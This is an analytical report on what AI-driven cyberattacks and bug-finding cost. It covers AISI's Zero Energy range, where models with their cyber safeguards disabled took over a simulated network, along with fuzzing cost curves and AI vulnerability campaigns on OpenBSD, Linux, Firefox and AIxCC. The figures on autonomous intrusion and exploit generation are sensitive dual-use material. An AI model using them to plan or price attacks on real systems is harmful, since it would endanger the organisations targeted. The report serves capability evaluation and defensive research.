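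The clearest published prices for a long attack come from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range so far. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The designers of AISI's earlier ranges deliberately left a route open, but Zero Energy had no such route, so a model had to find its own. The agent started with access to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the systems in the research part without help.

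In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

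| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

No completed run by either Astra model failed, so the cost per success is the average cost of a run. AISI's figures are medians, and a few slow runs could make the average higher. With twelve successes in twelve runs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate goes down to about 74%. At that rate, a success would cost about a third more if failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

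The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. News reports often led with these numbers, but they describe the best of twelve runs, and an operator can't know in advance which run will be the fastest. If AISI had stopped every run at $50, it would have paid $600 for one success. A limit at the median of $168 would have produced about six successes at up to $336 each. Letting the runs finish probably cost less per success than either limit, so for Zero Energy the cost per success was still falling as the limit rose over this range.

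Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. At $168, that is about $2.30 per million. AISI's earlier runs on narrow tasks averaged $10 under a limit of 50 million tokens, which is 20 cents per million if every run used its full budget, and more if many stopped early. Prices vary between models and types of token, so an operator can't work out what an attack will cost from a token budget alone.

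Several features of the test limit how far the result applies to attacks on real companies. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so people using the public versions would not get the same performance. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system responded to the attack. The test therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection, and a 15-hour run would give defenders a long time to notice it.

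AISI also misconfigured the test, which gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold in the network. The models still had no login details. The $168 is therefore closer to the cost of taking over a network from the inside than of breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

The simulated network was also smaller than a typical company's, with no cloud systems, no real users and none of the old equipment that organisations tend to accumulate. A smaller network has fewer ways in but is easier for an attacker to search. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

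Other limits mean the results may understate what the models can do. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and better agent software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent might have improved them. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

Even with these caveats, Zero Energy was a harder test than The Last Ones, which no model had completed before April. Two models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, although AISI had expected it to remain difficult for some time.

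### When a newer model does more than a larger budget

GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was 61% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. A larger budget could not have produced this saving, because GPT-6 Astra already succeeded in every completed run. Only a more efficient model, better agent software or cheaper tokens could lower the cost further.

GPT-6.2 Astra cost less mostly because it needed far fewer hours. Dividing the median cost by the median time gives about $10 an hour for GPT-6 Astra and $11 an hour for GPT-6.2 Astra.

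GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded reliably for a few hundred dollars, months after the older model had failed at every price AISI paid. The older model might also have succeeded with more tokens, but at an unknown and possibly much higher price.

Irregular found a similar improvement on FrontierCyber, its collection of 226 challenges on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group. Even when Irregular calculated costs at the same price per token for both models, GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper, so it must have used fewer tokens, or fewer of the expensive kinds. This agrees with McFadyen and colleagues' finding that newer models need fewer output tokens on tasks they can solve.

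A newer model doesn't always lower the price, however. On the web tasks that Dhakal and colleagues used, cost per success rose from 40 cents with GPT-5 to 72 cents with GPT-5.5. Over the two rounds, tokens per solved task fell from 2.27 million to 1.04 million, but GPT-5.5's tokens were more expensive. GPT-5.5 also had a higher cost limit and solved harder tasks, which raises the average cost per success even if no individual task costs more. When Dhakal and colleagues counted only successes that cost no more than GPT-5's limit of 75 cents, GPT-5.5 still solved 89 tasks, more than GPT-5 did in two rounds.

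An older model may still be cheaper for simple tasks that it already solves reliably. A newer model saves the most on long or difficult tasks, where the older one often fails or takes a long time. A larger budget can make success possible on these tasks, but beyond the budget where the cost per success is lowest, each further success costs more. A better model can lower the cost per success at every budget, so the same spending produces more successes.

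### What the prices leave out

Some published prices leave out failed runs. An average over successful runs, or the cost of the fastest run, can make an attack look many times cheaper than it is for somebody who pays for every attempt. For the same model on the same challenge, Irregular reports $7.15 for a successful run and $965 per success when failed runs are included.

Refusals can distort even a correctly calculated price. In the comparison by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge of any model, 42 cents by their method, but it solved only 9.4% of the challenges. It refused 106 of 117 attempts, and a refusal costs almost nothing. The price was low because the model hardly worked on most of the challenges, so it is a poor guide to what solving those would cost.

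Cost estimates usually leave out infrastructure too. Kassianik and colleagues count the model's tokens but not servers or storage, and they treat its command-line tools as free. AISI's estimates for Zero Energy likewise cover the use of the model. A real operation may need its own computers, accounts and network connections, and may have to replace them if a provider or a defender shuts them down.

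Tests also leave out the cost of choosing a target. The testers decide which system the agent attacks and what counts as success, and they often know that a solution exists. Zero Energy was more realistic in this respect because it had no planted route, but AISI still supplied the network and the goal. Outside a test, attackers have to find a target worth attacking, and they will spend some of their money on systems that turn out to be secure or worthless.

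Human work is the hardest omitted cost to estimate. People build the agent software, set up the runs and check the results, and their time may cost more than the tokens. The quality of the software also affects the token bill. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) ran the same model on ten security tasks with several agent programs. The model solved all ten tasks for $8.58 (86 cents each) with the best program, but only five for $49.34 (nearly $10 each) with another. Poor software could therefore raise an operator's cost per success more than tenfold, though a skilled operator might pay less than the testers did.

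Irregular considers cost per success most relevant to attackers who try many systems and lose little when an attempt fails. It is less useful against a single well-defended organisation, where one failed attempt may alert the defenders or close the route permanently. The chance of succeeding within the first few attempts then matters more than the price of each attempt, so a model that succeeds in 1.7% of runs is a poor tool even at $3.81 a run.

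## What does fuzzing show about the cost of each additional bug?

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided. The fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, such as small image files for an image viewer, and alters them at random. It runs the program on each altered input and records which parts of the code execute (the coverage). If an input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. Repeating this, often thousands of times a second, produces inputs that reach deeper into the program. A blackbox fuzzer doesn't observe which code runs, so it can't pick out the inputs that reach new code and build on them.

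When the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input that caused the crash. Many memory errors don't cause a crash by themselves, so testers often add a tool that stops the program as soon as a memory error occurs. None of this requires understanding the program, and adding more computers lets the fuzzer try more inputs.

### The same bugs sooner, but few new ones

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs. But each additional bug found in the same time multiplies the number of machines needed. If doubling the machines finds one more bug, finding ten more takes about a thousand times as many machines.

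Böhme and Falk's data came from more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs. They ran the fuzzer LibFuzzer for six hours on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, and on 25 programs from a Google test suite. They repeated each run 4 times for the OSS-Fuzz programs and 20 times for the test suite. They ran a second fuzzer, AFL, ten times on each of six programs, for four days on most and for 90 days on one. They tracked four measures of coverage, two for each fuzzer. They also counted the OSS-Fuzz runs that ended in a crash and the known vulnerabilities that LibFuzzer found in the test suite.

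Both counts rose by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of machines, and a straight-line fit explained at least 97% of the variation. On the test suite, running 32 machines instead of 1 for eight minutes found roughly four more vulnerabilities. Coverage mostly followed the same pattern but sometimes grew more slowly. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

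Böhme and Falk simulated 64 machines by treating a long run on one machine as a shorter run on several, so that six hours on one stands for 45 minutes on eight. This method assumes that machines share their progress perfectly, and the halved search time follows from that assumption. They did measure how slowly a run finds anything new. Real machines do worse than the method assumes. In a small trial, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that didn't share useful inputs achieved little more coverage than 32 blackbox fuzzers.

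The evidence on vulnerabilities is also narrower than the evidence on coverage. LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, so each run could find at most one bug. The vulnerability curves therefore show how the number of programs in which the fuzzer has found a bug grows, but not how long it takes to find a second or third bug in the same program. The coverage curves are the best evidence on that, because they count thousands of separate discoveries within one program.

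### Why the next bug costs more

The cost rises because some bugs are much harder to trigger than others. Suppose a random input triggers bug i with probability p_i. The chance that n inputs all miss the bug is (1 − p_i)^n, as with an agent's repeated attempts at a task. The expected number of bugs found is therefore a sum over all the bugs:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

A rare bug takes about 1/p_i inputs to find on average. The chance of having found it rises from about 10% after a tenth of that number to about 95% after three times that number, an increase of about five doublings of n.

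Now suppose each bug is half as likely as the last. Half of all inputs trigger bug 1, a quarter trigger bug 2, and one in 2^i triggers bug i. The table shows how long a fuzzer that tries 1,000 inputs per second would take to find each bug.

| Bug | Average inputs needed | Time on one machine | Expected number of bugs found by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second | 10.3 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 17 minutes | 20.3 |
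| 30 | about 1 billion | 12 days | 30.3 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 35 years | 40.3 |

Each doubling of the inputs adds one bug, so the next bug takes about as many inputs as all the earlier ones together. A thousand machines would find the first 30 bugs in about 18 minutes, compared with 12 days for one machine. If they ran for the full 12 days, they would find only about ten more.

This depends on the bugs having very different probabilities. If only one bug remained, doubling the machines would roughly double the chance of finding it, until that chance became high. If all the bugs were equally rare, most would turn up at around the same time. Böhme and Falk simulated 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 bugs with random probabilities that could be as low as about one in four billion. The discovery curve for one bug was S-shaped, but with 1,000 bugs the separate S-shapes added up to an almost straight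 line.

In the simulation with 1,000 bugs, each doubling adds about 31 bugs, compared with one in the table. The amount of fuzzing needed to find each new bug still grows exponentially, but it starts much lower. In a program with many undiscovered bugs, the first few doublings can therefore find many of them.

Böhme and Falk illustrate the later part of the curve with an imaginary case. Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, so Google runs 100 times as many for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find five more in a month. Böhme and Falk estimate that an attacker with twice Google's enlarged fleet would have a chance of about 15% or less of finding one, which seems too low. If a hundredfold increase finds five bugs, a doubling should find about 0.75 on average,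 so the chance of finding at least one should be about 50%.

The formula also assumes that each bug's probability stays fixed, as it does for a blackbox fuzzer. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that with a coverage-guided fuzzer, the chance of finding a particular error rises during the run. Each saved input can bring the fuzzer closer to code that was hard to reach. The formula therefore explains why it is plausible that each additional bug takes exponentially more fuzzing, but the evidence that this holds for coverage-guided fuzzers comes from the measured curves.

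### Estimating what a fuzzer hasn't found

A fuzzer that has found no bugs after a week may have nothing left to find, or it may need another week. Böhme (2018), in *STADS* (Software Testing as Discovery of Species), points out that ecologists face the same problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. In this analogy, each input is an insect, and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as a path through the code or a type of crash, is a species.

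Most of the information about unseen species comes from the rare ones in the sample. If many species have appeared only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared at all. Let f₁ be the number of behaviours seen exactly once in n inputs, and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Two standard estimates from ecology are then:

chance that the next input shows something new ≈ f₁ / n

number of behaviours still unseen ≈ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

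Böhme tried both on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, which he fuzzed with AFL for a week.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated inputs until the next new path | 142,000 | 1.3 million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

Based on these estimates, continuing made sense after 12 hours but probably not after 24. The remaining six days raised the estimated share by only about two percentage points, to 99.7%, and AFL found no crash in the whole week. But the estimates weren't very stable. The 12-hour figures imply about 6,370 reachable paths in total, while the end-of-week estimate was 5,408.

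When a fuzzer has found no bugs, STADS can't estimate how many remain, but it can put an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one. A new bug would count as a new behaviour, so this chance can't be higher than the chance of seeing any new behaviour. After AFL had run for 24 hours, the chance of seeing a new behaviour was about 1 in 1.3 million. AFL tried about that many inputs every 15 minutes, so a chance this small doesn't rule out finding a bug soon. The limit applies only to inputs that AFL can produce from these starting files.

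The estimate of the remaining risk can be too high or too low. One input may reach several new pieces of code at once, so the average number of new pieces per input can be well above the chance that an input finds anything new. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) points out that earlier work used this average to estimate the risk, which can make the estimate too high. Coverage guidance can make the estimate too low if the fuzzer is getting better at reaching a bug but the estimate assumes a fixed probability.

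The estimates are hard to check because nobody knows how much of a large real program a fuzzer could ever reach. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes generating large artificial programs for which that amount is known, and using a consistency check on real programs. If the estimate changes much when the same data is grouped into 60-minute instead of 15-minute intervals, it is probably unreliable.

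A more basic problem with long-range forecasts is that the data so far may show no sign of rarer bugs. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* considers a program with one group of fairly common bugs and another group that is far rarer. Once the fuzzer has found the common bugs, the curve looks flat until the fuzzer has tried enough inputs to start hitting the rare ones. Similarly, in Böhme and Falk's 90-day runs on the library libxml2, coverage rose slowly for a while and then suddenly began rising faster.

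### What large fuzzing campaigns have found

OSS-Fuzz typically runs one short fuzzing session per project each day, so its records show how the yield changes over years. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.12 million of these sessions from 878 projects. Fuzzing detected at least one bug in 36% of projects in the first session and 20% in the second. The rate fell below 5% for the first time in session 26 and then stayed around a median of 2.19%, even after thousands of sessions.

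The early drop fits the exponential-cost result, but the long steady period doesn't. If the programs never changed and each doubling of sessions found the same number of bugs, the yield per session would be roughly inversely proportional to the session number. Starting from 36%, it would fall to about 1.4% by session 26 and 0.04% by session 1,000. The comparison is rough because Shirai and colleagues count projects with at least one bug rather than individual bugs, but a rate of about 2% is far above what a fixed program should produce.

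The most likely reason for the steady 2% is that developers keep adding new bugs. Coverage had changed in about 80% of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 39% of those that didn't. In many of these sessions coverage had gone down, which probably means developers had changed the code. Shirai and colleagues also cite an earlier study that traced 77% of bugs found by fuzzing to recent changes. The steady 2% doesn't show that old, deeply hidden bugs take little fuzzing to find.

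Even new bugs can take a long time to find. Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *Raise or Check?*, cite a median of 324 days from when a bug is introduced to when it is fixed in OSS-Fuzz projects, although developers typically fix a bug within two days of its detection. To estimate how much extra fuzzing it would take to find vulnerabilities sooner, they used records of 968 vulnerabilities in 15 projects to simulate five ways of adding fuzzing sessions after risky code changes, with each session equal to one day of a project's normal fuzzing.

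The strategy that used the least fuzzing found 121 vulnerabilities with 11,084 extra sessions, or 92 sessions per vulnerability. The strategy that found the most vulnerabilities, 278, used 188,985 extra sessions, or 680 per vulnerability. Seventeen times as much fuzzing found only 2.3 times as many vulnerabilities. The amount of fuzzing explains only part of this difference, because the first strategy also relied on predictions of how much fuzzing each change needed, while the second relied on random choice. Kato and colleagues estimated these results without running the extra sessions. They assumed that a vulnerability detected 100 days after its introduction needed 100 sessions, and that running those sessions immediately would have found it.

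The compute needed per bug is very different when the same effort is spread over many programs. Nikolić and Jain (2024), in *Fuzzing at Scale*, collected 5,467 programs from Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. They ran two fuzzers, AFL++ and Honggfuzz, for three days each on 30 processor cores and found 4,908 bugs in 675 programs. This took 4,320 core-hours, or about 53 core-minutes per bug. Each program received only about 47 core-minutes on average, and the number of bugs was still rising when the campaign ended.

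Nikolić and Jain chose not to repeat the campaign on OSS-Fuzz programs because Google had already fuzzed them so heavily that a few more days were very unlikely to find anything new. *From Coverage to Causes* (2025) supports this expectation, reporting that leading fuzzers ran for a week on the latest version of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, without a single crash. Fuzzing can therefore find a bug in a little-tested program within a core-hour, but may find nothing in hundreds of core-hours on a program that has been fuzzed for years.

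Total coverage also depends on how an operator divides fuzzing time between programs. Nikolić and Jain's scheduler gives more time to programs in which the fuzzer is still reaching new code. In a test on 1,000 Ubuntu programs, the scheduler raised total coverage by 29% compared with giving every program equal time. In a separate comparison, replacing AFL with AFL++, a better fuzzer, while still giving every program equal time raised coverage by 14%.

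### What a bug costs in dollars

Few studies of large campaigns report the cost per bug. At an assumed 5 cents per core-hour, the Ubuntu campaign would have cost about $216, or 4 cents per bug.

*Enhancing symbolic execution with veritesting* (2014) estimates a cost of 28 cents per bug, but for symbolic execution instead of fuzzing. A symbolic execution tool analyses the conditions in a program's code to work out which inputs would lead down each path. The paper's tool found 11,687 distinct bugs across 33,248 programs from Debian, another version of Linux. The run used a private cluster, so the 28 cents is what each bug would have cost on Amazon's cloud service.

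The estimate of 28 cents per bug is consistent with the reported 18 months of processor time, and together they imply a price of about 25 cents an hour. The study's table of totals lists a run time five times as long, which at the same hourly price would mean about $1.40 per bug, so finding a crash was cheap even by that figure. The shorter time is more plausible because the tool spent less than 15 minutes on each program in each experiment, which limits the total to about 27 months.

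Exploitable bugs cost more to find. The researchers confirmed that 152 of the programs were exploitable, so the whole estimated bill of about $3,270 works out to about $22 for each. That figure is probably too high, because they didn't check every crash for exploitability. But it leaves out the labor of setting up the tool, sorting the crashes and confirming the results.

All of these prices are averages over short runs on many programs, where most of the bugs found are easy. They are a poor guide to the price of the next bug in a program like V8. In the example where each bug is half as likely to be found as the last, the first 30 bugs take an average of about 35 million inputs each, but the next one takes about a billion.

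Microsoft suggests that a software company keep fuzzing until the cost of finding and handling the next bug exceeds the expected cost of leaving it in place. That expected cost is the price of responding to a vulnerability, multiplied by the chance that somebody finds or exploits it. If the cost of finding each new bug grows exponentially, the value of a bug has little effect on when to stop. For example, if each bug costs twice as much to find as the last, a company that values bugs twice as highly should look for only one more.

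### What the curve leaves out

Many of the bugs in these counts are not vulnerabilities. By 2023, OSS-Fuzz had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs. Nikolić and Jain didn't assess how many of their 4,908 bugs an attacker could exploit, because there were too many to check. They counted each distinct crash trace as a bug, although one flaw can produce several traces. If easily found crashes are more or less likely to be exploitable than rare ones, the cost curve for exploitable bugs will differ from the curve for crashes.

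Coverage is only a proxy for finding bugs. A fuzzer can't trigger a bug in code that it never runs, but running the code once is often not enough, because the bug may need a particular value or sequence of events. Fuzzing also mainly finds errors in how a program handles memory. A program that shows one user another user's files may never crash, so a standard fuzzer could run it forever without detecting the bug.

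Each curve also describes only one fuzzer. According to Microsoft's article, a program can survive many millions of inputs from a sophisticated fuzzer, and then a new fuzzer with five lines of code can find many more bugs. The article suggests that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one running for a year. In a small example from *From Coverage to Causes*, three established fuzzers ran on a 2023 version of V8 for 96 hours and found two crashes between them, both after more than 80 hours. A new fuzzer that used features of the program's behaviour to guide its search also found two, after 5 and 23.5 hours.

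Under the formula for S(n), a fuzzer that makes every rare bug 1,000 times more likely to appear has almost the same effect as running 1,000 times as many inputs. In the example, this fuzzer finds about ten more bugs for the same money, but each further bug still costs twice as much as the last. A fuzzer that makes a different set of bugs easy to find can gain much more, because the first bugs in that set cost little to find before the cost per bug rises again.

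Giving a fuzzer access to more code has a similar effect. Fuzzing a library usually requires a fuzz target, a small program that passes the generated inputs to part of the library's code. People used to write these by hand, and much code had none. Google's *From finding to fixing* reports that in 2023 the company showed AI models could write and improve fuzz targets with less human effort. SC Media later reported that this had extended OSS-Fuzz's coverage by more than 370,000 lines of code in 272 projects, and that Google had used the approach to find 26 bugs. Running the old targets for longer would not have found bugs in code they could not reach.

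## Do AI agents find new bugs more cheaply than fuzzers?

The answer depends mostly on how thoroughly people have already fuzzed the program. In little-tested software, fuzzers have found crashes for a few cents each, far less than in any of the AI campaigns below. In software that people have fuzzed for years, finding the next bug could take a fuzzer longer than anyone would pay for, but AI agents have recently found new bugs there for an average of a few hundred to a few thousand dollars each.

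### Why the two curves look alike

An agent's success rate and a fuzzer's bug count both rise by a roughly constant amount each time the budget doubles, because tasks and bugs vary widely in how much effort they take. This explanation doesn't depend on how the search works, so the similar growth isn't evidence that agents search like fuzzers.

The curves also measure different things. AISI's security tasks are fixed in number and all have a solution, so an agent that fails one has missed something. An agent that solves the same task on all five attempts gets credit for all five. In a bug hunt, the number of bugs is unknown at the start, finding the same bug twice adds nothing, and an agent that reports no bug in a file may be right.

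Costs from tests with known flaws are a poor guide to the cost of finding new ones. In *Patch-to-PoC*, reproducing a known Linux kernel flaw cost less than $5 on average, including failures. OpenAI's agents spent about $1,280 for each kernel flaw they found themselves, although that figure also covers more work per flaw. The cheapest agent program in *Where Do the Tokens Go?* solved its tasks for 86 cents each, but every task came from a program with a known vulnerability, and the researchers told the agent where input enters the program.

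### Anthropic's campaigns on OpenBSD and FFmpeg

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two searches for bugs that Anthropic ran with its own model. In one, about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had been in the code for 27 years. If "several dozen" means 36 to 60, the average cost per finding was at most about $330 to $560.

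The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but the expected cost of finding it was closer to $20,000. Nobody knew beforehand which of the thousand runs would succeed, so somebody who wanted that flaw would have had to pay for the other runs too. Carlini and colleagues write that the under-$50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight".

Even $20,000 is a rough estimate of the cost of finding the flaw. If only one run in a thousand found it, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about one in 40,000 to one in 180. At $20 per run, the expected cost could be from about $3,600 to $790,000. This assumes the runs were interchangeable, but Anthropic assigned agents to different files and started with the most promising ones. For an operator who would be happy with any of the findings, the average of a few hundred dollars per finding is the better figure.

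Anthropic's other search covered FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video. Several hundred runs cost roughly $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw along with several other important vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many vulnerabilities the runs found in total, so the cost per bug can't be calculated. They don't consider the 16-year-old flaw critical and expect it would be hard for attackers to exploit.

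### A larger campaign on the Linux kernel

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that a single run of its automated system in 2026 confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them. Each vulnerability lets someone with limited access to a machine gain greater control of it. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the total cost at $1,213,430, or $1,280 per vulnerability.

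That price covers more than discovery, because the agents also built a working exploit for each flaw, according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026). *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a larger total of 1,724 kernel vulnerabilities that the model reproduced. If these came from the same run, each cost about $700.

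Not all of the flaws were new. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that people were already discussing a third of them publicly. Excluding those leaves about 632 flaws, at a cost of $1,900 each.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source software without human help. The organisers planted most of the flaws. DARPA reports that the teams found 86% of the planted flaws in the final, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

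This $152 is the average cost per successful task, not per bug. In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task can be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a report or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,360 successful tasks. But they found only 54 distinct planted flaws and 18 real ones, so each flaw cost about $5,000. That is probably more than one team working alone would pay to find a flaw, because several teams were searching the same code and some of the money went on patches.

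Even the share of flaws found depends on the total used. The presentation gives 77%, which is 54 of 70 known flaws. *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from the US health research agency ARPA-H, counts 63 challenges, which would make the share 86%.

Only $82,000 of the spending, or 23%, went to AI models, and the rest paid for other computing. The systems combined language models with fuzzing and other automated analysis, so the contest is evidence about hybrid systems rather than agents alone.

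A follow-up tested the systems on flaws that nobody had planted. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA offered the seven finalist teams up to $1.4 million in prizes for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83, so DARPA paid at most about $17,000 for each. The prizes don't measure the teams' costs, which may have been much lower.

The table compares the campaigns with the fuzzing of Ubuntu programs by Nikolić and Jain.

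| Campaign | Spending | Result | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing little-tested Ubuntu programs | $216, at an assumed hourly price | 4,908 distinct crash traces | 4 cents |
| Anthropic on OpenBSD | under $20,000 | several dozen findings | at most about $330 to $560 |
| OpenAI on the Linux kernel | $1,213,430 | 948 flaws with working exploits | $1,280 |
| AI Cyber Challenge final | $359,000 | 72 distinct flaws, 54 of them planted | $5,000 |

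The averages can't be used to rank the methods, because a crash trace takes much less work than a working exploit, and the Ubuntu programs were far easier targets. AI-guided searches also look for neglected software. De Wachter and colleagues searched more than 4,000 projects with three desktop computers, favouring widely used projects without known fuzzing, and confirmed 187 memory errors. Their small open-weight model only suggested which code to examine first. People and stronger agents then checked the candidates. The study doesn't evaluate that stage, so the total cost per confirmed error could be much higher than the use of three desktop computers would suggest.

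### Firefox and the cost of checking reports

The best-documented results from a software maker come from Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 in a single effort, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. Outside researchers reported another 41. The remaining 111 were split roughly equally between other work with Mythos Preview, other AI models, and fuzzing and other techniques combined. In total, AI found about 345 of the bugs and fuzzing found at most about 37.

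Mozilla doesn't say how much the search cost. It says more than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. There were hundreds of bugs to fix at once, so this work may well have cost more than the tokens.

Bug counts from different dates aren't always comparable either. Mozilla used to group many internally discovered bugs under one public identifier. It now publishes a separate advisory for each memory error, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, who warn that the number of public identifiers alone is not a reliable measure of security.

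False reports used to make AI searches impractical. Mozilla tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which read the code without running it and raised too many false alarms. Newer agents can write a test, run it and drop any suspected bug that they can't reproduce. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 Firefox bugs that Anthropic submitted from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were real. Like a fuzzer's crash, a report tested this way comes with an input that anybody can run again.

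Checking an AI agent's bug reports can cost more than searching for the bugs. De Wachter and colleagues cite a case in which a model with no supporting tools found a real kernel flaw, but with about 50 false reports for each real one. If an expert who costs $100 an hour needs half an hour to check each false report, that adds $2,500 to the cost of one bug, about twice what OpenAI paid per kernel flaw. Smith (2026), in *Contrast Security*, reports an even larger gap, with $315 in tokens to scan two million lines of code and $128,000 to sort through the results. That estimate covers one codebase and comes from a company that sells security products.

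Even correct reports can burden volunteer maintainers. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) predicts a "firehose of bug reports" for maintainers already short of time. The security firm is working with OpenAI and more than 30 open-source projects to find and patch bugs before that happens. But AI tools can also help maintainers. According to De Wachter and colleagues, the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, credits them with a large batch of real fixes. De Wachter and colleagues also list Google's Big Sleep, an agent that found flaws in the database SQLite in 2024 and 2025. It started by looking for variants of bugs that developers had already fixed.

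### Whether agents escape the fuzzing curve

Agents may escape the curve because they search differently. A fuzzer finds a bug only when one of its inputs happens to trigger it. An agent can read the code, identify a likely mistake and write a test for it, so a bug that would take a fuzzer a trillion inputs may take an agent only a few attempts. The best example is a flaw in FFmpeg. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without exposing it. Mozilla also says that flaws in the barriers between parts of the browser are notoriously hard to find by fuzzing, and that AI covers this code much more thoroughly.

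This is good evidence that agents find different bugs than fuzzers do, but weaker evidence that they are better at finding bugs in general, because any bug left after years of fuzzing is one that fuzzers missed. A fair comparison would also let agents search new code first and count what fuzzers find afterwards. Fuzzers would probably still find something, since fuzzing and other techniques accounted for about 37 of Firefox's fixes in the same month as the AI search.

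Some bugs are also harder to find than others for an agent that reasons about code. Its chances of finding particular bugs will be very different from a fuzzer's, but they can vary just as widely, and its curve should then have the same shape. An agent can start by finding many cheap bugs that fuzzers missed and still face rising costs afterward.

A better model can start this process again. Carlini and colleagues gave several models one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes. The older models caused about 250 to 275 crashes each, nearly all in the two least serious of five categories. The newer Mythos Preview caused 595 in those two categories alone and took full control of ten programs. The crashes aren't necessarily separate bugs, because several entry points may lead to the same one. But each model had the same number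 of runs, so extra attempts can't explain the difference.

Other jumps between models are harder to interpret. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's security programme had produced 24 exploits of the same general kind for the Linux kernel, compared with 948 in November. The June report doesn't give the budget, so OpenAI may have spent far more the second time. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* quotes Mozilla's count of 22 Firefox bugs from the work with Opus 4.6, before Mythos Preview found 271. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 by November. Mozilla's earlier scans may have missed these, or developers may have added some since April.

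We would expect this sequence if each new model starts a new curve, finding the bugs it makes easy to find and then slowing down. But the slowdown is still a prediction. Mozilla wrote in May that it hadn't found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, and none of these counts shows how quickly any one model's rate of discovery was falling.

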